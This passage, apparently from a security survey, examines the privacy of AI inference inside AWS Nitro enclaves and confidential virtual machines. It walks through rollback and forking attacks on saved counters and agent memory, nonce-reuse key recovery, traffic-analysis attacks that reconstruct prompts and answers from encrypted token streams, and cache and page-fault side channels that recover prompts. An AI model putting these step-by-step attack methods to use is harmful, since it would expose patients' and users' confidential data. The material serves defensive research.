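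A serious bug in any component endangers everything in the enclave. Suppose the clinic can attach PDF files, and a malicious file lets an attacker take over the program that reads them. The hypervisor does not separate programs within the enclave. Linux permissions could in theory confine the attacker, but Trail of Bits considers such internal boundaries pointless, because an attacker who controls any part of the enclave undermines both its isolation and its attestation. The enclave's launch measurement would also stay the same, so checking it would not alert the clinic.

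### Nitriding

Most server software expects an ordinary network connection, which an enclave lacks. Nitriding, an open-source toolkit from the browser company Brave, provides one. AWS recommends it in its blog post, and Xie and colleagues built their router on it. Brave archived the original repository in May 2023 and continues development under the name nitriding-daemon.

Nitriding creates a TAP interface, a network card simulated in software, inside the enclave. A partner program on the parent passes traffic between this interface and the internet. When the enclave starts, nitriding can generate a TLS key and obtain a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. It then decrypts incoming requests and forwards them to the application, so the application needs no encryption code. Applications that don't use HTTP can receive connections directly, but they must provide their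 own encryption.

The clinic has to trust the part of nitriding inside the enclave, but not the proxy on the parent, because the proxy handles only ciphertext. Winter and colleagues counted fewer than 1,700 lines of code in the trusted part, plus nine direct third-party dependencies, including a complete implementation of the TCP network protocol. They wrote nitriding in Go, which prevents most memory errors. Xie and colleagues report 851 lines of trusted code for their relay, but that figure leaves out nitriding and the Linux system beneath it, which an auditor would also have to consider.

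Nitriding also slows traffic. On a small EC2 instance, Winter and colleagues measured 3.6 gigabits per second into an enclave over plain vsock, but only 0.3 with nitriding. At those speeds, 10 GB of model weights would take about 22 seconds to load over plain vsock and about four and a half minutes through nitriding. The difference hardly matters for a short patient note. Xie and colleagues found that their enclave and client-side checks added about 2 milliseconds to a small request compared with running the same relay on the host.

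A general network connection also makes it easier for compromised code in the enclave to send data out. Developers who need only a few destinations can use separate vsock proxies for them, as AWS does for its key management service.

The operator may need to give the enclave secrets after it starts, because the image cannot hide them. Winter and colleagues suggest sending them through a special web address. They warn that an operator could also use this address to load new code, so the program must accept only narrowly defined data. That restriction may not be enough for an AI service, because an operator could send in a secret system prompt, which is only text but can change how the model treats the clinic's note.

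### Time and randomness

If an attacker could set the enclave's clock back, the enclave might accept an expired TLS certificate or an old message. The parent cannot do this to a correctly configured Nitro enclave, because a Linux component called kvm-clock gets the date from the hypervisor. The processor's own counter only measures elapsed time, and when Trail of Bits started an enclave without kvm-clock, the date was 30 November 1999. Trail of Bits recommends that applications check that kvm-clock is in use and use Unix time for security checks, because local time can jump backwards when daylight saving ends.

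In a confidential virtual machine, a clock that depends on the untrusted hypervisor would let the attacker choose the date.

The enclave also needs random numbers to generate its keys. If the parent could predict those numbers, it could work out the TLS private key and read the clinic's note. An enclave starts from the same image every time and has no disk to save randomness from an earlier run, so it needs a fresh supply at each start. Linux mixes random numbers from the processor with those from the Nitro Secure Module, a device inside the enclave that also supplies attestation documents.

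Trail of Bits advises developers to check that Linux has selected the module's generator and to use a kernel newer than version 5.17.12, which made important changes to the random number code. Applications should get random numbers from Linux rather than directly from the module, so that they benefit from the mixing. They can also request extra randomness from AWS's key management service over an encrypted connection.

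### Saved state and rollback

A service that needs to keep data across restarts must store it outside the enclave. Encryption prevents the parent from reading or altering the stored data, but the parent can still carry out a rollback attack by returning an older version.

Suppose the model owner allows the operator 1,000 summaries, and the enclave saves its count through the parent so that a restart does not reset it:

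1. After 400 summaries, the enclave encrypts the number 400 and gives the file to the parent, which keeps a copy.
2. The enclave continues until it reaches 1,000 and then refuses further requests.
3. The operator stops the enclave, starts the same image again and supplies the old file.
4. The enclave decrypts the file and finds it authentic, because a genuine enclave wrote it. The counter says 400, so the operator gets another 600 summaries.

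The operator can repeat this indefinitely. Attestation does not reveal the attack, because the enclave is running the right software. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Rollbaccine*, with a limit on password guesses. They explain that a running enclave can detect an old file by comparing it with a record in memory, but a restart erases that record. The enclave then cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary crash.

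Adding a version number to the file does not help either, because the restarted enclave does not know which version is the latest. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* shows that this can expose a secret key. The common encryption method AES-GCM needs a different one-time number for each encryption. If an enclave chooses these numbers at random, it should use the same key no more than 2³² times, but it cannot reliably keep count.

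In the example, an attacker makes the enclave create and encrypt signing keys until a one-time number repeats. The attacker can then alter encrypted data without detection, and flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. A signing key *d* has a public key *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a public point on a curve. Flipping the last bit of *d* changes it to *d* + 1 if the bit was 0, or *d* − 1 if it was 1. The attacker asks the enclave to sign a message with the altered key and checks whether the signature matches *Q* + *G* or *Q* − *G*, which reveals the bit. The attacker can repeat this for the other bits.

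#### Protecting the counter

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only increase and which the host cannot reset. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how it works. For each update, the system computes a hash *D* of all the saved data and combines it with the current counter value *c* to produce

seal = Sign(*H*(*D* ‖ *c*))

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. When the program later reads the data, it checks the signature and compares *c* with the trusted counter. An old file has a lower value, so the program rejects it.

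Early versions of Intel's SGX had such counters, but TDX and AMD's SEV do not. Burke and colleagues therefore assume a separate security chip or a trusted counter service. A Nitro enclave also needs something outside it to keep the count. In the example, the model owner could do this on its own server and have the enclave request permission over an encrypted connection before each summary. If the operator blocked the request, it would get no summary.

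The enclave also has to save the new count before it returns a summary. If it returns the summary first, the operator can stop it before it saves the count and get the summary without it being counted. Chu and colleagues point out that this is not a rollback attack, because nobody has restored old data, so rollback protection does not prevent it.

Detecting a rollback keeps the enclave from using old data, but the newer data may still be lost. Rollbaccine, Chu and colleagues' system, also recovers the data by copying disk writes to other machines. It slowed most of their tests by no more than 19%, but throughput fell by 71% in one test that saved data very frequently. It works with ordinary disks and needs no changes to the application, so it suits confidential virtual machines better than Nitro enclaves.

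*SecureValueRecovery2*, a system from the messaging service Signal, protects users' secrets with a PIN and a limit on guesses. It keeps the secret and the guess count in the memory of several enclaves, which must agree on every change. Restarting one enclave does not reset the count, because the others still have it.

#### Conversation memory

AI assistants that save information from earlier conversations are also vulnerable. Suppose the clinic tells an assistant on Monday that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the enclave saves this in its encrypted memory file. On Tuesday the operator restarts the enclave with Sunday's copy of the file, without reading or altering its contents. The assistant then has no record of the allergy and may leave it out of the next summary.

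An operator can also start two copies from the same file and give them different inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* calls this a forking attack and warns that it can leave an agent with separate, inconsistent memories. Each copy would have its own valid history, so the clinic might not notice that its messages were going to different copies.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that adds a trusted counter value to each entry in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent can detect old data. Such protection is still uncommon. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds that current systems only partly ensure that an agent's stored memory is up to date.

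A simpler solution is to keep no memory in the service. The clinic could store its own conversation history and send it with each request, though this would make its messages longer. Xie and colleagues' router also keeps nothing between requests, so it has no enclave state to roll back. However, its usage records are on the host, where the operator can still roll them back.

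## What the host learns from encrypted traffic

When TLS ends inside the enclave, the parent instance carries the clinic's note and the summary only as ciphertext. It can still observe each message's length, timing and connection. Researchers have used this kind of information to identify the topic of a conversation, and sometimes to reconstruct much of its text.

### The leakage profile of AEGIS

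A leakage profile is an explicit list of what the host learns even when every protection works. Xie and colleagues wrote one for AEGIS, their router for coding assistants. AEGIS relays requests and answers inside a Nitro enclave, while the operator's host handles accounts, billing and the choice of provider. In slightly simplified notation, the profile is

*L* = (|*b*|, |*r*|, timing, cadence, status, retries, credential, account, provider, server name, IP address, record sizes, usage)

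Here |*b*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the request and the response. Cadence is the timing with which the pieces of a streamed answer arrive. The server name is the provider's domain name, which TLS normally sends unencrypted when a connection opens. TLS divides its data into records and encrypts each one separately. Usage is the number of tokens.

The host learns some of these items by watching traffic. The enclave gives it others on purpose, because the operator needs them to route and bill requests:

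| Direction | What passes | What never passes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to enclave | The request, once the customer's software has checked the attestation | Any plaintext before that check |
| Enclave to host, for routing | The customer's credential; labels for the model, platform and session; accounts that have failed | The request's text; any destination |
| Host to enclave, for routing | Names of the provider, policy and account; a billing label; the provider's credential | A network address; any change to the text |
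| Enclave to provider | The unaltered request, the provider's credential and approved headers | The customer's credential; a destination of the host's own choosing |
| Enclave to host, for billing | Token counts, status and response time | The prompt, the response and the content of tool calls |

Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks by a malicious operator. The operator could rewrite a command the model sent for the assistant to run, or replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. It could also make these changes only under certain conditions, to avoid detection by auditors, or search the traffic for passwords and keys. All four attacks worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS, because they require plaintext, which on AEGIS exists only inside the enclave.

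The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds. By comparison, a typical model call takes about a second.

### The equal-leakage definition

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality through a game between the host and a challenger:

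1. The host chooses two requests, *b*₀ and *b*₁, that have the same leakage: *L*(*b*₀) = *L*(*b*₁).
2. The challenger secretly picks one of them at random and sends it through the router.
3. The host watches everything it can, and may interfere with the session.
4. The host guesses which request the challenger sent.

A host that guesses blindly is right half the time. The system is confidential if no practical attacker can do noticeably better, so that

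|Pr[correct guess] − ½| ≤ a negligible amount.

The proof bounds the host's advantage by the sum of its chances of breaking the enclave's memory isolation, the enclave's correct execution, the attestation, the encrypted channel to the customer, and the encrypted channel to the provider. It assumes that everything the enclave program reveals to the host depends only on *L*. Xie and colleagues support this assumption with tests but have not proved it for the actual code. They exclude leaks through shared hardware, such as processor caches.

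This guarantee is weaker than "the host sees nothing". Suppose the clinic asks whether a note mentions HIV, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". Two notes of the same length could produce answers of three and two characters. Because their leakage differs, the host cannot choose them as a pair in the game, so the definition does not cover them. A system could therefore meet the definition and still let the host infer the diagnosis from the size of the answer.

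The profile also includes exact timing and the size of every record. Two realistic requests will rarely have the same profile unless the service makes them look alike, which AEGIS does not do.

### From record sizes to words

TLS hides the content of a message but not its size. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a constant:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

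Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the clinic's summary reads "Patient is allergic to penicillin." and the tokenizer cuts it into "Patient", " is", " allergic", " to", " pen", "icillin" and ".". With the leading spaces, these tokens have 7, 3, 9, 3, 4, 7 and 1 characters. If each record also carries 100 bytes of overhead, the parent sees the following:

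| How the enclave sends the summary | Record sizes in bytes | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One token per record | 107, 103, 109, 103, 104, 107, 101 | The length of every token |
| Two tokens per record | 110, 112, 111, 101 | The combined length of each pair |
| One token per record, padded to 16 characters | 116, seven times | The number of tokens |
| The whole summary in one record | 134 | The total length |
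| The whole summary in one record, padded to 1,000 characters | 1,100 | That the summary has at most 1,000 characters |

Different texts can have the same token lengths. For example, "Patient is reacting to penicillin." could produce the same sizes as a different sentence. An attacker therefore uses a language model to find the most plausible text that fits the observed lengths.

Batching (sending several tokens in one message) hides detail about individual tokens, but the message format can still reveal how many tokens a message contains and their total length. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that messages from the DeepSeek API carried about 264 bytes of metadata per token. An 804-byte message therefore contained three tokens, with a total of 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters.

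Random padding hides the lengths of individual tokens better than the total length of an answer. If the enclave adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each token of a 400-token answer, the attacker can't tell how much padding any one token has, but knows that the total will be close to 400 × 7.5 = 3,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of about 92 bytes. If the answer has 1,800 characters, the attacker can typically estimate its length to within about 5%.

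Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. A model generates its tokens one after another, so a longer answer takes longer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses total response time to estimate the number of output tokens. It points out that this signal comes from how all such models generate text, not from an optimization that an operator could turn off.

### Attacks on commercial services

*What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), by Weiss and colleagues, described the first well-known attack of this kind. They found that AI assistants sent each token as it appeared, either alone or together with all the text so far. In the second case, the difference in size between successive messages gave the new token's length. They trained a language model to infer the text from the sequence of token lengths. The attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*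 (2026). Cloudflare responded by adding a field of random length to each streamed token.

Whisper Leak, by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, aims only to recognise conversations about one chosen topic. The researchers had a language model write 100 variants of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each variant 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses, keeping 20 of the 100 variants for testing.

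The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags.

For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an attacker could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic.

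That projection is uncertain. At that ratio, one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations would cut the precision to 50%, and the experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out such a rate. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection cautiously. However, their classifiers improved with more training data, and they did not test longer conversations, which would give an attacker more traffic to analyze.

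The providers were notified of the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. All the published results predate these fixes.

#### Recovering whole conversations

NetEcho tries to recover both the prompt and the response. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations along with their traffic. The attacker then compares the victim's traffic with these recordings to identify the topic and find similar conversations. Using the similar conversations as examples, a language model writes text that fits the sizes observed in the victim's traffic. The attacker sends these guesses to the application, checks whether they produce similar traffic, and refines them.

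Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70% of each conversation, by their measures of similarity, in medical and legal applications built on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Their medical prompts came from structured data and asked the model to choose from a list of diseases, so a doctor's free-form note would probably be harder to recover.

They also found that defences are often lost before the text reaches the user. A company may receive padded or batched text from a model provider but then stream it token by token through its own chatbot. Of the seven common set-ups they examined, only the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had complete protection.

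AEGIS also loses any padding or batching in the provider's own connection, because it divides the provider's response into new records before sending it to the customer. An extra field like Cloudflare's should still reach the customer, because AEGIS copies the response byte for byte.

#### Leaks through speculative decoding

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model or another fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The service can send several tokens at once when the guesses are right, but sends only one when they are wrong. Predictable passages therefore produce larger messages than surprising ones.

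Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. On a remote server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, they were right 77.6% of the time when the model's output was fairly predictable. With more random output, accuracy fell to 24%, compared with 2% for guessing. In separate tests with three other speculative methods, they trained on one wording of each question and tested on another, and still identified up to 40% of the questions.

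Padding every token to the same length does not stop this attack, because the number of tokens in each message still varies. Wei and colleagues reported accuracy above 50% even with token lengths hidden.

### Why the parent has a better view than an eavesdropper

These studies mostly assume an attacker on the network, such as an internet provider. The parent of a Nitro enclave has several advantages over that attacker.

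The parent can measure the gaps between tokens more accurately than an observer across the internet, because it receives each message directly from the enclave, before network congestion changes the timing. Wei and colleagues tested an earlier method that relied on these gaps, with the server more than 1,500 miles from the user. It identified only 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. A busy enclave would still disturb the timing, but the parent controls incoming traffic and could hold back other requests while it measures one.

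The parent can also detect where each conversation begins and ends. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assume in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* that the attacker can separate the traffic of one interaction from the next. An outside observer may have to separate it from many users' mixed traffic, but the parent accepts each connection itself. In AEGIS, the host also receives a separate usage report for every request.

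The operator can also easily get training data by sending prompts of its choice to its own enclave and recording the traffic, using the same software, hardware and model as the clinic. Xie and colleagues note that a remote eavesdropper must get access to the traffic and train a model to reconstruct text from the particular target, but that neither is an obstacle for the operator.

Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest what the operator could learn. They recorded 60,000 interactions with ten openly available models and sorted the prompts into six categories, such as summarization and code generation. From encrypted traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. For prompts they had not trained on, they identified the category 67.4% of the time using only the responses and 51.7% using only request sizes, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

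These figures come from a closed test, in which the attacker knows all the possible models and categories in advance. This assumption is realistic for an operator, who chooses the model and knows roughly what customers use it for.

### Traffic between parts of a service

An AI service often consists of several programs. For example, an orchestrator may send the clinic's note to a classifier that checks for forbidden content, and then to the main model. When all three run in one enclave, their messages stay inside it, but separate Nitro enclaves cannot connect to each other directly, so messages between them must pass through the parent.

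If the classifier replies "safe" or "unsafe" over an encrypted connection, the host can tell the answers apart by size because "unsafe" is two characters longer. Padding them to the same length would not hide the result if the orchestrator calls the main model only after "safe", because the host would see whether that call took place. The orchestrator would also have to make the same calls in both cases and ignore any output it didn't need.

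Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a service built on AMD's confidential virtual machines, in which an orchestrator combines the results of several models over encrypted and attested connections. Meta says it designed the system so that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can observe information that would help them infer a classifier's output, such as the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and the classifier.

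The service also discloses some text deliberately. If a WhatsApp user's question requires current information, a model inside the protected machine writes a search query and sends it in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, and does not link them to the user's identity. Users can see the queries and can turn the feature off. A full leakage profile for such a service would have to include up to 500 characters of readable text per prompt.

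Services in which several AI agents work together produce more revealing traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. They identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model. Using a single agent's traffic, they reached 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. With all size information removed, they still reached 54% to 59% from the order and timing of the calls, compared with 10% for guessing, so padding alone would not hide the kind of task.

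### What padding and delay cost

Wei and colleagues measured how well several defences work, as did McDonald and Bar Or. Wei and colleagues report how often the attack identified the right question, while McDonald and Bar Or report the combined precision and recall score.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad every message to 1,024 bytes | Falls to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much data, counting only the text | Wei and colleagues |
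| Add up to 48 random bytes to each message | Falls from 100% to 27% for the most exposed speculative method, and close to 2% for two others | 5 to 8 times as much data | Wei and colleagues |
| Combine the tokens from 20 steps | Falls from 100% to 52% for the most exposed method, and from 65% to 9% for another | Text appears in bursts, with 20 times the wait between them | Wei and colleagues |
| Add random text to each token | 97.5% to 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages | McDonald and Bar Or |
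| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Less smooth streaming | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic | McDonald and Bar Or |

The last three rows are for GPT-4o mini, for which the defences worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or thought that random padding probably removed the attack's practical risk for now, but warned that better attacks could change this.

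Even a 230-fold increase adds little data to a short text. A 400-token summary with every token padded to 1,024 bytes would take about 0.4 MB, less than many photos. A clinic would hardly notice the extra traffic, but a service with millions of users might. Padding each token still reveals the number of messages, so the enclave would also have to pad the whole answer.

Request lengths need similar treatment. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on leaks from tokenizers in enclaves, notes that prompt length remains directly visible and proposes sorting requests into size classes. If the clinic's software padded every note to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 KB, the length would reveal at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information. Notes above 1 KB would at most double in size.

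*Mirage* (2026) delays responses to defend against attackers who use response times to detect whether a server has recently processed similar text. It delays the entire stream because, if only the first token were delayed, the later tokens would still arrive on their original schedule, and the unusually short gap after the first one could reveal the delay. To make fast responses look like slow ones, it delays them to match a time that about 97% of slow responses meet. Shorter delays leave detectable differences.

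Such a shift preserves the gaps between tokens, so it would not stop an attack that uses those gaps. The clinic could prevent that attack by giving up streaming. The enclave would then pad the finished summary to a standard size and send it at a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds after the request. The clinic would wait longer for most summaries, and any that took more than 30 seconds would need a second fixed time.

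These defences have to run inside the enclave, because the parent could disable anything outside it. Xie and colleagues suggest building them into the measured software so that customers can check for them, but leave this to future work. If every request and answer had the same size and timing, far more pairs of requests would meet the equal-leakage condition, and the guarantee would come much closer to "the host sees nothing". But AEGIS also reports exact token counts to the host for billing, so the operator could still learn the length of each answer from those counts unless AEGIS rounded them or charged a flat fee.

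## What the host can infer from shared processors and memory

An enclave runs on the same physical machine as its host. Isolation and encryption stop the host from reading the enclave's memory, but they don't always hide which parts of that memory the program uses, or when. If the clinic's note determines which memory the program accesses next, a host that can track those accesses learns something about the note without decrypting anything.

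### Four channels open to a hypervisor

The hypervisor under a confidential virtual machine still allocates the machine's memory, supplies its disk and runs on the same processor. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three side channels that result from these jobs: page faults, page allocation and disk reads. The processor's cache is a fourth. All four require only software, unlike the memory-bus probes described earlier.

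A processor manages memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. The hypervisor can make a page temporarily unavailable, as it must when moving a running virtual machine to another server. When the program next accesses that page, the processor pauses the program and reports a page fault to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can repeatedly block pages and restore them one at a time to get an ordered list of the pages the program used. In TDX, the hypervisor cannot edit the translation tables itself, but the TDX module blocks and unblocks pages at the hypervisor's request.

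The host learns less from page allocation. A confidential virtual machine often starts with only part of its memory and requests more pages as it needs them, so the hypervisor can tell when the program loads something large and roughly where in memory it goes.

The disk also belongs to the host. The virtual machine can encrypt its files, but the hypervisor has to fetch each block, so the host can see which blocks the virtual machine requests.

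Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. To exploit a shared cache, the host fills part of it with its own data, waits, and then times how long that data takes to load. A slow load means something pushed the data out, probably the protected machine using an address that maps to the same part of the cache. This method reveals memory use in finer detail than page faults do, but the results are noisier because other programs also use the cache.

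### Why language models are exposed

Most of a language model's computation leaks little through shared processors and memory, because a matrix multiplication normally reads every weight in the same order, whatever the text. Table lookups are the exception.

The tokenizer is the clearest case. It looks up a number for each piece of text, and many tokenizers keep these numbers in a hash map, a table divided into thousands of short lists. A public formula determines which list a piece of text belongs to, and the program goes through that list until it finds a match. In one such table, "Hello" is in list 2,813, right after "PAINT". Someone who knows the table and sees the program stop at that entry can tell that the text contained "Hello".

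Other tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge neighbouring pieces, looking up each possible pair in a table. *OTRO* explains that an observer can replay this process from the memory addresses alone, because the pairs the program checks in each round show which pair it merged in the round before.

The model then uses each token's number to fetch a row from its embedding table. In Llama-2-7b, a row has 4,096 two-byte values, or 8 KB, so it fills two whole pages and page faults alone could identify the token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) demonstrated a cache version of this attack on models running on ordinary computers. After the model produces its answer, the detokenizer turns the numbers back into text with another set of lookups.

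### TDXRay

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used page faults and cache activity together to recover prompts from a TDX virtual machine. The machine ran llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, on a recent Intel server processor. The attackers controlled the hypervisor but had no physical access and no help from software inside the machine.

They first had to find the tokenizer's table, whose pages are scattered in memory, so they sent their own prompts and watched which pages the program used. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens took up 2,175 pages, or about 59 tokens per page. The search took roughly six hours, but the result stays valid until the program restarts.

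After that, one observation of each prompt was enough. The page faults showed which page each lookup reached, and the cache showed which 64-byte line the program read there. If two tokens shared a line, the attackers could often tell them apart by checking which one belonged in the list the program was searching. The result also contained fragments from failed lookups, so the attackers used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to pick out the original prompt.

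They tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions and scored each result by

similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|)

where *P* is the prompt, *P*′ the recovered text, and *d* the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Recovering "penicillin" as "penicilin" would score 90%. In a further test they used 500 invented personal profiles and counted how often the raw output contained a given detail exactly.

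| | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with less than 50% similarity | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

A user would find the observation hard to notice, since tokenizing a question still took an average of only 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma.

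These figures assume that the attackers have already located the table. The experiments used one virtual processor and one prompt at a time, and a busy service that tokenizes several notes at once would produce a record that is harder to interpret. The small size of the models matters less, because a larger model with the same tokenizer makes the same lookups. Moving the model to a confidential GPU does not prevent the leak, because the tokenizer normally stays on the main processor.

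### The chip makers' replies

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice named after the paper, that software inside the protected machine can prevent this type of attack if developers follow Intel's guidance on side channels.

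In a similar notice about *TDXRay* (2026), AMD said the techniques were known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues tested only Intel processors, and their techniques use Intel features, but other researchers have demonstrated page-fault and cache attacks on AMD's design.

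Both companies leave the problem to software developers. That is reasonable to ask of developers of cryptographic libraries, who have long dealt with such leaks, but less reasonable to ask of an operator who installs a standard tokenizer and expects the hardware to keep prompts private. Hornetz and colleagues point out that TDX offers no way to switch off the page-blocking requests, even for virtual machines that never need them. Software therefore cannot stop the hypervisor from collecting the list of pages, though it can make the list uninformative.

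### SparSEEty and skipped weights

Matrix multiplication is safe only if the program reads all the weights. In each layer of a model, a token activates only some of the neurons (units that each have their own set of weights), and the weights of an inactive neuron contribute nothing to the next step. Some programs skip these weights to run up to twice as fast, but the weights they read then depend on the text.

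Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a program that uses this shortcut, inside a TDX virtual machine. In most of their models one neuron's weights took up 8 KB, so a page fault on either of its two pages showed that the neuron was active. They used the disk and page-allocation channels to learn where each neuron's weights had gone when the program loaded the model.

Watching every neuron in the first layer would have slowed the model by 33% to 114%, which an operator or customer might notice, so the attackers chose a small set that best distinguished between tokens. Fifteen neurons can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 on-off patterns, in theory enough for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. In practice several tokens share a pattern, so the attackers watched more neurons. When more than one token still matched, they used the model to rank the possible next tokens given the text recovered so far, and took the most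 likely match.

With 100 neurons, at most 0.028% of the neurons in the layers that use the shortcut, they recovered prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95 on all five models and five sets of text. BLEU measures how many short sequences two texts have in common, and 1 is a perfect match. The model ran only 3.7% to 7.2% slower. Hornetz and colleagues had suggested that software inside the virtual machine could detect such spying by its unusual number of page faults, but an attack with so little overhead would be harder to detect.

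With fewer neurons, the errors can be plausible. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". A similar error in a patient's date of birth would look normal to anyone reading the stolen note.

The attack requires a copy of the model's weights, but not permission to send the model prompts. The weights are easy to get if the service is built on a public model. Jo and colleagues also tested models with a small private adapter, a common way to customise a model, without using the adapter in the attack. The attack still reached a BLEU score of at least 0.98 on four of the five models with 200 neurons, and 0.91 on the fifth with 400. A developer who keeps the whole model secret would be better protected, unless the attacker could learn the patterns by sending enough prompts.

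A service can avoid this attack by reading all the weights, but it then loses the extra speed. Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, naturally have few inactive neurons, and Jo and colleagues had to modify PowerInfer to ignore the weakest half. Running the whole model on a GPU would also prevent the attack. Splitting the model between processor and GPU is less reliable. With the less active half of the neurons on the processor, three of the five models still leaked everything to an attacker watching 50 neurons.

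### The detokenizer attack

In September 2026, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues recovered a model's answers by monitoring the detokenizer (*Detokenization Leaks*). They attacked ordinary laptops and desktops, not enclaves. Their spying program needed no administrator rights, ran on the same core as the model, and monitored the core's smallest cache, L1.

That cache has only 64 sections, so thousands of tokens look alike, and a single observation identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers adapted the method of *What Was Your Prompt?*, the earlier attack on token lengths, and trained a language model to find text that fitted the whole sequence. Another model, used to grade the results, rated 57% to 93% of the full answers in general and medical conversations as keeping their meaning. The reconstruction could still make errors that would matter to a doctor. One changed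 "weight loss strategies" to "weight loss surgery", and the grading model counted it as a success.

### What carries over to Nitro

The parent of a Nitro enclave is not a hypervisor, so most of these channels are closed to it.

| Channel | Hypervisor of a confidential virtual machine | Parent of a Nitro enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | Can block pages and record each access | Cannot change the enclave's page tables |
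| Page allocation | Sees each request for more memory | Sees only the fixed amount it gave up at launch |
| Disk reads | Sees which blocks the machine reads | The enclave has no disk, but the parent sees whatever the enclave fetches through it |
| Shared cache | Can share every level, including a core's own caches | Cannot share a core, but may share the L3 cache |

AWS's own hypervisor is in a position to use such channels, but a Nitro customer already trusts AWS not to read the memory directly.

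An enclave could reintroduce the disk channel if it fetched encrypted pieces of a model through the parent only when a prompt needed them, because the parent could see which pieces the enclave requested. Loading the whole model at the start avoids this.

Because an enclave takes whole cores, the parent cannot run a program beside it on the same core, and the attack by Weiss and colleagues would not work. However, many cores share the L3 cache. AWS writes that some sizes of instance "can share some last level cache lines non-simultaneously" ("last level" normally means L3). Whether an instance shares L3 with another depends on the processor design and the size of the instance, and customers can work it out from the layout of the cores. In the same document, AWS does not say whether an enclave shares L3 with its parent, only that AWS's side-channel protections apply to enclaves automatically.

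Trail of Bits found little further information on what "non-simultaneously" means. If it means only that a cache line holds one instance's data at a time, that is true of any cache and would not prevent an attack, which relies on one program pushing out another's data. AWS also says that an enclave shares no cores or memory with its parent, but that would still allow them to compete for space in L3. Trail of Bits concludes that, in the worst case, an enclave shares L3 with its parent or with other enclaves, and calls it debatable whether anyone could exploit this.

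*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason for concern. It reports a complete attack by one customer on another in a public cloud, despite the noise from other customers' programs. Earlier attacks on the last-level cache had mostly taken place on machines that the researchers controlled and that ran little else.

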